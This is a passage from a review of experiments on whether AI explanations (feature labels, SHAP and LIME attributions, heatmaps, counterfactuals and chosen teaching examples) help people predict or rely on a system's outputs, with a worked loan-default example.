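Language models make the same mistakes when they write the labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an automated labeller had called "web development instructions". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own labeller, so they do not show how common such errors are. But *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports that automated explanations tend to be too broad. And when Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to their instructions for writing new texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature described.

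High scores don't rule out these errors, because the test may be easy to pass. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test in which a judge sees a text with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description. Language-model judges averaged 84 per cent accuracy on stored results for GPT-2. A rule that only counted the marked words, without using the description, reached 97 per cent. It worked because, for each feature, the software had marked the same number of words in every text that didn't activate the feature. The rule had to be given that number.

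The judges do not seem to have relied on this clue, since one of them did equally well after Chen removed it. The descriptions also carried some information about the features. On newly prepared texts for 49 features, a judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, compared with 0.01 when it received descriptions of the wrong features. Even 0.33 leaves most of a feature's behaviour unexplained.

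*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result similar to the one for random directions in BERT. Autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that scores depend more on choices such as the texts and labelling model than on the autoencoder's design. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a label will work on other texts.

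### Simplified models that fail on new cases

Researchers sometimes study a simplified version of a model instead of labelling its parts, and this can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models learned to match brackets almost perfectly in arrangements they had not seen, and got about 75 per cent right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

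The researchers then simplified the part of each model that finds the matching bracket, keeping only the few dimensions along which its internal numbers varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often differed from it on new ones. It kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that the original needed for new arrangements. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled those arrangements.

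Another simplification made the model attend only to the bracket it rated most relevant. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so people relying on it would have overestimated the original. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new input and not on another.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one component that helped to copy words from earlier in the code, the model made the same prediction as the original for 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61 per cent in unfamiliar programming languages. They found no gap for Java code with deeper nesting. They used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the results do not show how large the gap would be in a modern chatbot. *Learned feature representations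 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of how such gaps can arise. In one network, keeping two dimensions was enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

### Labels that reach laypeople

A concept label given to a layperson may be a specialist's overfitted guess. Suppose engineers at the bank read the ten loan applications that most activate a feature and call it "ability to repay", because all ten applicants have high incomes and have held the same job for years. If the feature responds only to time in the job, a well-paid applicant who has just changed employer will wrongly expect it to count in her favour, even though she has understood the label correctly.

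Her misreadings add to the engineers' mistakes. Suppose that for 80 per cent of applicants, the label, read as the engineers intended, correctly predicts whether the feature activates, and that she reads it as they intended 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, she will be right for 68 per cent of applicants. This includes 64 per cent where neither she nor the engineers made a mistake, and 4 per cent where their mistakes cancel out.

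She is unlikely to discover the engineers' mistake, because she sees the label and not the applications behind it. Methods that start with a concept and look for a matching direction, such as concept activation vectors, also depend on which examples are chosen. So when laypeople predict badly from a concept label, researchers need to check whether the label fits the feature, using near-misses and cases from another source, before they conclude that people misunderstood the label.

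## Experiments with explanations that point to input features

Feature attributions score the parts of a system's input instead of naming what goes on inside it, so they avoid the risk of a wrong label. But scores that are correct for one loan applicant can still lead people to predict the system's decision about the next applicant wrongly.

### Making an attribution, and misreading it

Suppose a lender's system predicts applicants' risk of default using only whether they have missed payments before and whether they are self-employed. It predicts 70 per cent for self-employed people who have missed payments, 30 per cent for employees who have missed payments, and 10 per cent for everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the average prediction is 30 per cent.

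A widely used method called SHAP measures each prediction from this average. Ana is self-employed and has missed payments, so her predicted risk is 40 points above average. SHAP divides the 40 points between her two details:

1. Reveal the missed payments first. People who have missed payments average 50 per cent, so this detail adds 20 points. Self-employment then takes the prediction to 70, adding another 20.
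2. Reveal the details in the other order. Self-employed people average 40 per cent, so self-employment adds 10 points and the missed payments add the remaining 30.
3. Average the two results. The missed payments get 25 points and self-employment gets 15.

| Applicant | Missed payments | Self-employed | Average | Points for payment record | Points for type of work | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
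| Ana | yes | yes | 30 | +25 | +15 | 70% |
| Ben | yes | no | 30 | +15 | −15 | 30% |
| Cara | no | yes | 30 | −25 | +5 | 10% |
| Dina | no | no | 30 | −15 | −5 | 10% |

Every row adds up, but the points measure how far a detail moves the prediction from the average, not what would happen if the detail changed. Ana may conclude that taking a job would cut her risk by 15 points, when it would cut it by 40. Cara may expect a job to cut hers by 5 points, when it would make no difference.

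Ana's row is a local explanation, meaning it covers one prediction. It doesn't support the general rule that self-employment adds 15 points, because self-employment affects the prediction only for people who have missed payments. Nobody could discover that condition from her row alone. A system that adds a fixed amount for each detail has no such conditions, so its weights hold for every case.

### Two visible weights, and eight

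*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a system of this simpler kind on 3,800 laypeople in four preregistered experiments. The system estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood by adding $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom to a fixed amount. Some people saw these weights, while others saw only the estimates. Other groups had a version that also used six more details, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, again with or without visible weights. Both versions gave the same rounded estimates for the apartments in the experiments, so only the presentation differed.

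In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those who had the system's help then predicted its estimates for new apartments and, after seeing each estimate, guessed the selling price. People who saw two weights predicted the system best, while those who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned the comparison involving eight weights, but they found the same result in a second experiment, in which 750 other people saw prices a tenth as high.

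The number of weights may not be the only reason. One of the eight weights was negative, so an extra room lowered the predicted price. The negative weight corrected for the overlap between rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, which makes statistical sense but contradicts what most people know about apartments.

The weights also stayed on the screen, so people could do the sum without having learned anything. A pilot study provides some evidence that people did learn. Those who had seen the two weights for earlier apartments guessed prices for new ones that were closer to the system's estimates, even before they saw those estimates.

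Being able to predict the system did not help people catch its mistakes. One apartment in the experiments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the system overpriced it because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the system's weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who did not. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own prices before they saw the system.

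Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing weights again made people worse at correcting the estimate when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one.

People who saw no weights instead expected the system to price the odd apartment lower than it did, apparently because they assumed it would account for the strange layout, as they had. This looks like belief projection. It made their predictions of the system worse but may have improved their own price estimates, because the low predictions they had just entered gave them a better starting point.

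### From single cases to a general rule

Most systems that need explaining don't simply add a fixed amount for each input feature, so researchers approximate them near one input. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the system's output for each and fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs. Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation on two neural networks. One network predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

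In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, they predicted how changes to an input would affect the network's answer, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer.

Before they saw explanations, students predicted about 71 per cent of answers correctly on the income records. LIME raised this by 11 points over the two tests combined, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On film reviews it added only 1 point. Explanations that compared the input with a typical case the network had learned produced the only other clear gain, 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation.

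These two gains are weak evidence because Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if no explanation works. The margins of error were also wide, so the study could have missed real benefits. Still, the contrast between records and reviews is plausible, because age or education means roughly the same in every record, whereas a word's effect depends on the sentence around it.

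One film review shows how a local approximation can mislead. The network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film, "rich with human events", as positive. LIME listed five words and gave each a weight under 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. The network's answer became negative when the researchers changed three of those words, although a reader would reasonably conclude from the weights that changing a few words could not matter. After students saw explanations of various kinds, only seven of their 13 predictions for this case were right.

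Students could not tell which explanations would help them. Their ratings of how well an explanation showed the system's reasons did not predict whether they would answer correctly. They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of all the methods, which did not clearly improve their answers.

Chromik and colleagues studied more closely how non-technical users turn local explanations into a general rule. Their lending system combined the votes of 100 decision trees, using seven details about each applicant. Participants saw SHAP values as red or blue shading on a table of loan requests. For one request, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 points from a base of 32 per cent. Participants could load more requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

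They then answered eight questions without the shading. In six they chose one of five ranges for an applicant's predicted risk, and in two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The 40 people in the supervised study averaged 2.85 and the 107 online averaged 2.66. They had learned something about the system, but nobody took the test without first seeing the shading, so we can't tell from the scores whether the shading helped.

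Six of the supervised participants thought aloud. One decided that credit history alone determined the prediction, then found an applicant who didn't fit the rule. Some remembered part of a pattern, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, but overlooked another detail that mattered, such as gender. Some assumed that each extra dependant would push the risk in the same direction, and called the system illogical when it did not. The rural rule looks like overfitting, since it came from a few shaded rows and left out a condition. The assumption about dependants came from participants' existing beliefs.

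Participants overestimated how well they understood the system. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing predictions alone and 4.75 after seeing the shading. The rating hardly changed when they wrote down how the system worked or took the test. It fell only when they saw their scores, to 3.64, which was lower than before they had seen any explanation.

In the supervised study, the rating had already dropped from 4.60 to 3.95 after the writing task and ended at 3.73. Supervised participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with seven online. Asking people to explain a system may therefore expose the illusion of explanatory depth, but only if they make a serious attempt.

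### Heatmaps that show where to look

For photographs, an attribution usually takes the form of a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Colin and colleagues tested six ways of making heatmaps on 1,150 people, using three classifiers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with other images. They could look back at the examples, so the test did not depend on memory. These were their scores in the last round:

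| Task | Correct without heatmaps | Correct after training with heatmaps (range over six methods) | Methods significantly better over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 63% | 68–84% | 3 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 79% | 80–86% | 3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59% | 54–63% | 0 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The researchers chose images so that it was wrong about half of them, so someone who predicted its answers by naming the animal would score 50 per cent. Heatmaps drew people's attention to the background, where they could recognise the snow. This corrected a mistaken assumption about what the classifier used, and people could easily name the feature it did use.

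With the foxes, a heatmap might show that the classifier used the ears but not whether it responded to their shape, width or colour. Colin and colleagues describe this as showing "where" but not "what". As evidence, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, though this pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The usual automated measure of faithfulness did not identify the useful methods, and some of the least useful ones scored highest.

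Heatmaps can also make predictions worse, as Shen and Huang (2020) found in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* They showed online workers photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly, gave them the correct labels, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps, made by three methods, of the prediction they were trying to guess.

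In the first experiment, accuracy was 81 per cent without heatmaps and 73 per cent with them. The two groups saw different photographs and many workers took part in both groups, so the researchers ran a stricter version with the same 200 photographs for both groups and different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63 per cent compared with 73 per cent without them. The two experiments involved 150 people in total.

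In the stricter experiment, the effect of heatmaps depended on the kind of mistake the classifier had made. They lowered participants' accuracy from 84 to 66 per cent when the classifier had confused two things that look alike, and from 59 to 41 per cent when it had relied on the setting, such as labelling a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" when there was none. When the classifier had labelled a different object in the picture, heatmaps raised accuracy slightly, from 71 to 74 per cent, which could be chance.

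The design of the test may explain part of the harm. The researchers drew the four false options at random from about 1,000 labels, so the classifier's answer was often the only one that resembled the photograph. People could do well by looking for that resemblance, and the heatmaps may have distracted them from it. Heatmaps did help in the study by Yang and colleagues, where the researchers had selected the heatmaps for teaching and people chose between only two labels.

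A heatmap can be hard to read even when it determines the classifier's answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies of 50 people each. One method, BagNet, makes a heatmap of the evidence for every possible label and chooses the label with the most evidence. People saw four of these heatmaps for a photograph of a bird and were asked to pick the one for the label BagNet had chosen, which was in principle the reddest. They were right 50 per cent of the time when BagNet had identified the bird correctly and 30 per cent when it had not, while guessing would give 25 per cent. With Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, the corresponding figures were 69 and 54 per cent.

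When participants saw only one explanation at a time, they tended to believe the prediction. For the bird photographs, they accepted 66 to 76 per cent of correct predictions, depending on the method, but also 54 to 67 per cent of wrong ones. As in the lending study, they rated their own understanding lower after they saw their scores.

### A more faithful image explanation

Some methods divide an object, such as a bird, into parts and show how much each part contributed to the model's output. This seems closer to how a person might describe the object, but the credit given to one part can come from elsewhere in the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested this by painting over one part at a time with a uniform colour. Five existing methods still gave the covered part between 66 and 86 per cent of its original credit, because their networks mix information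 from the whole image before scoring the parts. An explanation could therefore lead someone to think the wing mattered when the credit came from the beak.

The researchers built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that processes each part separately and adds up the scores for parts and pairs of parts. When a part was hidden from the classifier, the explanation gave it only 6 per cent of its previous credit. IsoPartFormer's explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part much better than the other explanations did.

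They then ran a pilot study with 33 people. For each bird, participants saw one explanation for each of four possible species. They chose the same species as the classifier 51.5 per cent of the time with IsoPartFormer, compared with 46.5 and 33.3 per cent for two other part-based methods and 38.4 per cent for Grad-CAM. The researchers report this rate of agreement as simulatability.

We cannot yet conclude from these figures that greater faithfulness improved prediction. Each method had 99 answers, so the lead over the next-best method was 51 answers to 46, and the researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. They also asked participants to pick the bird's true species, warning them that the classifier could be wrong, and then measured simulatability by how often the answers matched the classifier's. Anyone who spotted a mistake and chose the true species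 was therefore counted as failing to predict the classifier. When participants had to judge whether the classifier was right, Grad-CAM did best, with a balanced accuracy of 65 per cent compared with 53 for IsoPartFormer.

### Conclusions an explanation doesn't support

People can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about an explanation. Some statements concerned information the explanation contained, while others concerned information it left out, for which the right response was that the explanation did not settle the matter. The researchers used faithful explanations of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, so that any error would come from the reader.

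One study compared four explanation formats: a description of the model itself, a chart of which inputs led to which output, a list of how important each feature was, and a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the input that would alter the output. People understood the chart and the importance list best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew unsupported conclusions from an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

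Chromik and colleagues saw people wrongly infer general rules from explanations of single loans, and Xuan and colleagues found that people also made the opposite error, drawing conclusions about single cases from explanations of a whole model. For example, a list of the details that matter most to the lender's system overall might correctly rank self-employment second. Cara could easily conclude that being self-employed had counted against her, although the system would have made the same prediction if she had been an employee.

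Counterfactual explanations avoid that mistake because they describe what would happen if a detail changed. But people may think they describe the world as well as the system. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including his education, whether he owned an office plant and whether he rented a penthouse.

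In the first experiment, 93 people were split into three groups. One group only considered the factors. The second was also told that an AI system had used them to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third was told this too, and was given a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated how well each factor predicted salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

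Counterfactual explanations made people more likely to treat the factors mentioned as causes of a higher salary. The researchers had invented the explanations, which gave no information about causes. A penthouse may help a system predict a high salary because well-paid people can afford one, but renting one won't raise anyone's salary. In a second experiment, reminding people that AI systems pick up correlations, which are not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

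People who make this error can still predict the system's output, so a prediction test would miss it. Someone who believes the explanation will correctly expect the output to change if Tom buys a plant, and will be wrong only about his salary. The error matters when people act on the explanation. For example, a loan applicant might change a detail that makes the lender's system more likely to approve her but doesn't affect whether she can repay.

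### When pointing to features helps

The clearest gains came when people had only a few things to learn and each meant something to them on its own, such as two weights for an apartment or the snow behind a husky. The husky classifier was a neural network, so the system does not have to be simple, as Popowski and colleagues also found. The heatmap showed people where to look, though it did not name the snow.

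When a feature's effect depends on other features, an attribution can give people a new surface pattern; they may adopt a rule such as "self-employment adds risk" without the condition that makes it true. Think-aloud comments in the lending study suggest that this happens, but the test scores can't confirm it because the researchers did not compare predictions for loans people had seen with predictions for new ones.

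Researchers could check this with the lender's system by showing people attributions only for applicants who have missed payments, such as Ana and Ben, and then asking them to predict the system's output for applicants who have not. People who had overfitted would expect Cara to get a higher risk than Dina, although the system gives both 10 per cent. A comparison group that saw the same applicants and the system's predictions, but no attributions, would show whether the attributions had made this error more common.

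## Experiments with examples chosen to teach

A teacher can show people more instructive examples of an AI's decisions and let them work out the rule, instead of explaining the decisions people have already seen. This way, nobody needs to score features or name concepts.

In the loan example, one more decision, the approval of 29-year-old applicant 7, ruled out the age rule. Approving anyone else under 40 would also have ruled it out. Well-chosen cases can also make the right rule more precise. After seven decisions, the income limit could be anywhere between $41,000 and $58,000. A refusal at $49,000 and an approval at $51,000 narrow that range to $2,000. If applicants' incomes were spread evenly from $20,000 to $80,000, it would take about 60 random applicants, on average, to narrow it as far.

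### Bayesian Teaching

Bayesian Teaching chooses examples by predicting what a learner will conclude from them. For the loan system, it would work like this:

1. Set the target inference, which is the conclusion the learner should reach. Here it is that the system decides by income.
2. Model the learner. Suppose she thinks the age rule has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the income rule 40 per cent, and expects the system to break its rule one time in ten.
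3. For each possible set of examples, use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly she would believe the target inference after seeing it.
4. Pick a set at random, giving each one this chance:

P(choosing a set) = her belief in the target after that set, divided by the sum of these beliefs over all the sets

With three possible pairs of decisions, the results are:

| Pair of decisions | Her belief in the income rule | Chance of choosing the pair |
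|---|---|---|
| Age 52, $71,000, approved; age 26, $24,000, refused | 40% | 18% |
| Age 29, $75,000, approved; age 26, $24,000, refused | 86% | 38% |
| Age 29, $75,000, approved; age 58, $30,000, refused | 98% | 44% |

The first pair fits both rules, so it doesn't change her mind. Both decisions in the third pair contradict the age rule.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied the method to an image classifier. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given a photograph. They saw four of the classifier's training photographs as examples, two from each category. The examples were always meant to teach the classifier's own label, even when it was wrong, as when it labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole".

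The researchers' model of the learner was a version of the classifier that could learn a category from two photographs. It calculated how well the new photograph fitted each pair of examples, and gave the set this score:

Score = fit with the pair from the classifier's category, divided by the sum of the fits with both pairs

If the barn photograph had a fit of 0.6 with the two flagpoles and 0.2 with the two barns, the score would be 0.75. Sets that scored above 0.8 counted as helpful.

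The researchers used the same principle to make heatmaps, treating parts of a photograph as small examples. They hid random parts of each photograph 1,000 times and recorded the probability the classifier still gave the photograph's label. They then averaged the 1,000 versions, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities. This procedure is mathematically the same as an existing attribution method.

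In the experiment, 631 people each made predictions for 150 photographs without feedback. The classifier had labelled 50 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. These were the results for people who saw no explanations and people who saw both helpful examples and heatmaps:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations (76 people) | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| Helpful examples and heatmaps (66 people) | 79% | 44% | 55% |

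Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them. Explanations made them more likely to expect mistakes, which improved their predictions because the classifier was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs. If the classifier had been right about 90 per cent of the photographs, and people had responded to each kind of photograph as they did here, the explanations would have lowered their overall accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent. The explanations would have helped only if the classifier was right less than about 64 per cent of the time.

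Heatmaps and whole examples helped in different cases. Heatmaps made people's predictions more accurate when the classifier was wrong and less accurate when it was right. They were good at exposing mistakes about familiar things, since most people can tell a barn from a flagpole and could notice that the heatmap emphasised the weathervane more than the building.

Examples had no significant effect overall. Helpful sets led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. This advantage may be partly because some random sets had very low scores and pointed people towards the wrong label. Examples helped most when the classifier was right about unfamiliar categories, such as two breeds of terrier, so they may have taught people to tell the breeds apart without teaching them anything about the classifier.

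The experiment also didn't test whether people could learn a rule and apply it to new photographs. Each photograph came with its own examples, which stayed on the screen. The researchers chose the helpful sets to make the photograph look as if it belonged in the classifier's category, so the examples could reveal the answer.

### Teaching people when to defer

People working with an AI system need to know when to let it answer for them. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to teach this. The method assumes that a learner remembers the cases she was taught and applies the lesson from one of them when a new case is similar enough. Otherwise, she does what she would have done without teaching. Each lesson has a radius, which is how different a new case can be from the taught one before she stops applying the lesson.

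The method chooses teaching cases as follows:

1. For each case in a large collection, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. Try each case with different radii, and add the one that would prevent most of the learner's mistakes.
3. Repeat, allowing for what she has already learned.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that this reduces mistakes by at least 63 per cent as much as the best possible set of the same number of cases would. The proof assumes that people learn as the model describes and never apply a lesson where it is wrong.

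In the teaching session, the learner first answers a question, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next she sees two contrasting neighbours, which are similar questions on either side of the lesson's boundary, like the loan applicants earning $51,000 and $49,000. The same advice applies to one and the opposite advice to the other. She also sees ten words typical of the questions the lesson covers. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words, which she can reread during the test.

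The researchers tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 150 online workers in three groups of 50. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The taught group studied nine cases, then took a 15-question test in which they could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. A second group studied examples with important words highlighted, but saw no contrasting neighbours. A third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

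Scores, out of 100, measured how closely the wording of an answer matched the correct one. The taught group averaged 58.2, the untaught group 57.6 and the highlighting group 52.9, so teaching gave no clear overall advantage over no teaching. But the untaught group could see the AI's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching. The taught group did better than the untaught group on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they handed over to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

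The workers' written rules help to explain these results. A correct rule named a topic, such as musicians, and said whether the AI was good or bad at it. Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group wrote correct rules, though that was more than the 14 in the highlighting group. Another 14 people in the taught group wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. One such rule was that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. A question about a singer fits both rules, so even an example chosen to teach can leave people with the wrong one.

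People who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. Knowing the rules probably helped, but careful workers may also have been better at both writing rules and taking the test. Even those with the right rules averaged only 53.4 on the questions they handed over, so they didn't always follow the rules.

### Rules written by a language model

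Because half the learners had failed to describe the lessons correctly, a later version of the method has a language model describe them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how 25 untrained people used an AI. A program then found groups of similar cases in which people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did. A language model described each group. The program then looked for a case outside the group that fitted the description well and a case inside it that fitted badly, and the language model used these counterexamples to revise its description.

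One group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of traffic. After receiving counterexamples such as a busy city street at night, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

The researchers tested this training on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with advice from an AI. Training significantly raised their accuracy, from 77.2 to 82.6 per cent. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent with a simpler training, which gave people practice and feedback on cases chosen by another method but no written rules. The difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the written rules caused the gain.

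The second task used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5. People were right 74.4 per cent of the time with training and 75.0 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that there was less to teach, because GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than people were and its explanations sometimes contained signs of uncertainty. People who received no training but saw the rules as recommendations while they worked were right 69.8 per cent of the time, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

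This version no longer relies on examples alone, but also states the lesson in words. In both tasks, the researchers measured the quality of people's final answers, which could improve because people used the AI better, even if they got no better at predicting its output.

### Similar cases as explanations

A simpler way to choose examples is to show people the cases that the system treats as most similar to the one they are predicting. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested this with a classifier that decided whether photographs were about baseball. They asked 149 people to predict its answers for three blocks of 20 photographs and gave them feedback after each prediction. In the second and third blocks, about half the participants also saw the four photographs nearest to the current one on a map of the features the classifier used.

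In the last block, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for those who did not. The classifier was right about 14 photographs in every block, so someone who recognised baseball perfectly and assumed the classifier would agree would have scored about 14. That is higher than the score of those who did not see neighbours, and only slightly lower than the score of those who did. Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9 per cent in the first block to 92.4 and 93.4 per cent in the next two.

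An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that people did not get better at predicting a classifier over several trials. In the baseball study, some people did change their ideas. One decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves, while another said they only became more confused.

The nearest neighbours may be poor examples to show when a system makes a mistake. If a classifier misreads a badly written 4 as another digit, the nearest examples of that digit may be badly written too, which makes the mistake look reasonable. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) therefore select typical examples of the digit the classifier named. Their method builds an average image of each digit, identifies the parts that matter most to the classifier, and picks the three training images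 closest to the average in those parts.

They tested it on 98 people using digits from Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were unlikely to know. Half of the classifier's 36 answers were wrong. People who saw typical examples judged 70 per cent of the answers correctly and took 12.9 seconds per answer, compared with 65 per cent and 15.7 seconds for people who saw nearest neighbours. Those who saw typical examples were better at spotting mistakes and no more suspicious of correct answers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were with it.

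The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show how much either kind helped. Participants also judged whether the classifier was right, rather than predicting its answer. The method ranks examples by how closely they match the average digit, not the image being judged, so the examples mainly show what the digit should look like. As with the terriers, people may have learned more about the categories than about the classifier.

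### Choosing moments from an agent's behaviour

A program that plays a game or drives a car makes too many decisions for anyone to watch them all. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, shows people the moments when the program's choice most affects how well it does. But *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two programs may act alike at those moments even if one is much better overall.

Another approach is to choose moments according to how viewers will generalise from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two models of the viewer. An imitator expects the program to do what it did in the most similar situation she has seen. A goal-inferrer works out the program's goal and predicts its actions by planning how to reach that goal. The researchers chose a set of moments to suit each kind of viewer. Simulated viewers predicted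 67 to 100 per cent of the test decisions correctly after seeing the set made for them, but only 11 to 33 per cent after seeing the other set.

The researchers then tested 147 people, who each saw one set and predicted nine decisions. One program chose drug treatments for simulated patients, and the other moved around a grid of coloured squares.

| Program | Set made for imitators | Set made for goal-inferrers | Guessing |
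|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the treatment task, 78 per cent of people said they had looked for similar patients, and the set of examples made for imitators worked better. In the grid task, 27 per cent described inferring goals, 15 per cent described imitating, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of set made no difference there, even among those who inferred goals. That group predicted 66 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 27 per cent for the imitators, so how people reasoned mattered more in this task than which moments they saw.

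Some people thought the grid program was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. Neither model of the viewer accounted for people inferring a rule from this surface pattern.

Teachers can also aim examples at mistakes that learners are known to make. Narayan took the most common wrong predictions from an earlier study of robots and asked new learners to explain and correct them. For example, many people had underestimated how much a robot avoided mud, so learners saw a wrong path that cut through mud instead of going round it. This did not significantly improve predictions, but there were only 12 to 14 people in each group. Learners did not feel that the wrong examples had taught them more. In pilot tests, people tended to find a question more informative when it confirmed what they already believed.

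### What the teacher has to know

Choosing good examples requires an accurate model of the learner. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by teaching 30 cases to simulated learners. Without teaching, the learners' accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below the best possible. Teaching reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the teacher had full information about the learners, and to 6.9 points when it had no information about their initial habits of relying on the AI. But when it had no information about which questions they could answer themselves, the gap was 13.5 points, so most of the benefit was lost. The researchers had neither kind of information in their experiment with real workers.

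The teacher also has to know where the system fails. Mozannar and colleagues first examined a real question-answering model, but found only a few small groups of questions on which it did badly. They simulated an AI instead, so that they could check whether people had learned the right lessons. The simulated AI's errors followed topics exactly, and people learn simple, consistent boundaries like these more easily. Teaching may work less well for a system whose errors are rare and scattered.

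A teacher can prepare people only for the cases and misconceptions she has thought of, even if she understands both the learner and the system. The nine cases in the Wikipedia study left out two of the 11 topics. When taught workers handed questions on those two topics to the AI, they scored 43.0, compared with 51.4 on the topics they had studied. The sample was too small to rule out chance.

In the loan example, a teacher who suspects that people will notice age can show them a young applicant who gets a loan. But if all the approved applicants happen to own cars and none of the others do, an observer may conclude that the system approves car owners. Such a coincidence is most likely when the teacher uses only a few examples. With four decisions and 20 irrelevant yes/no details, the chance that at least one detail fits perfectly is 93 per cent.

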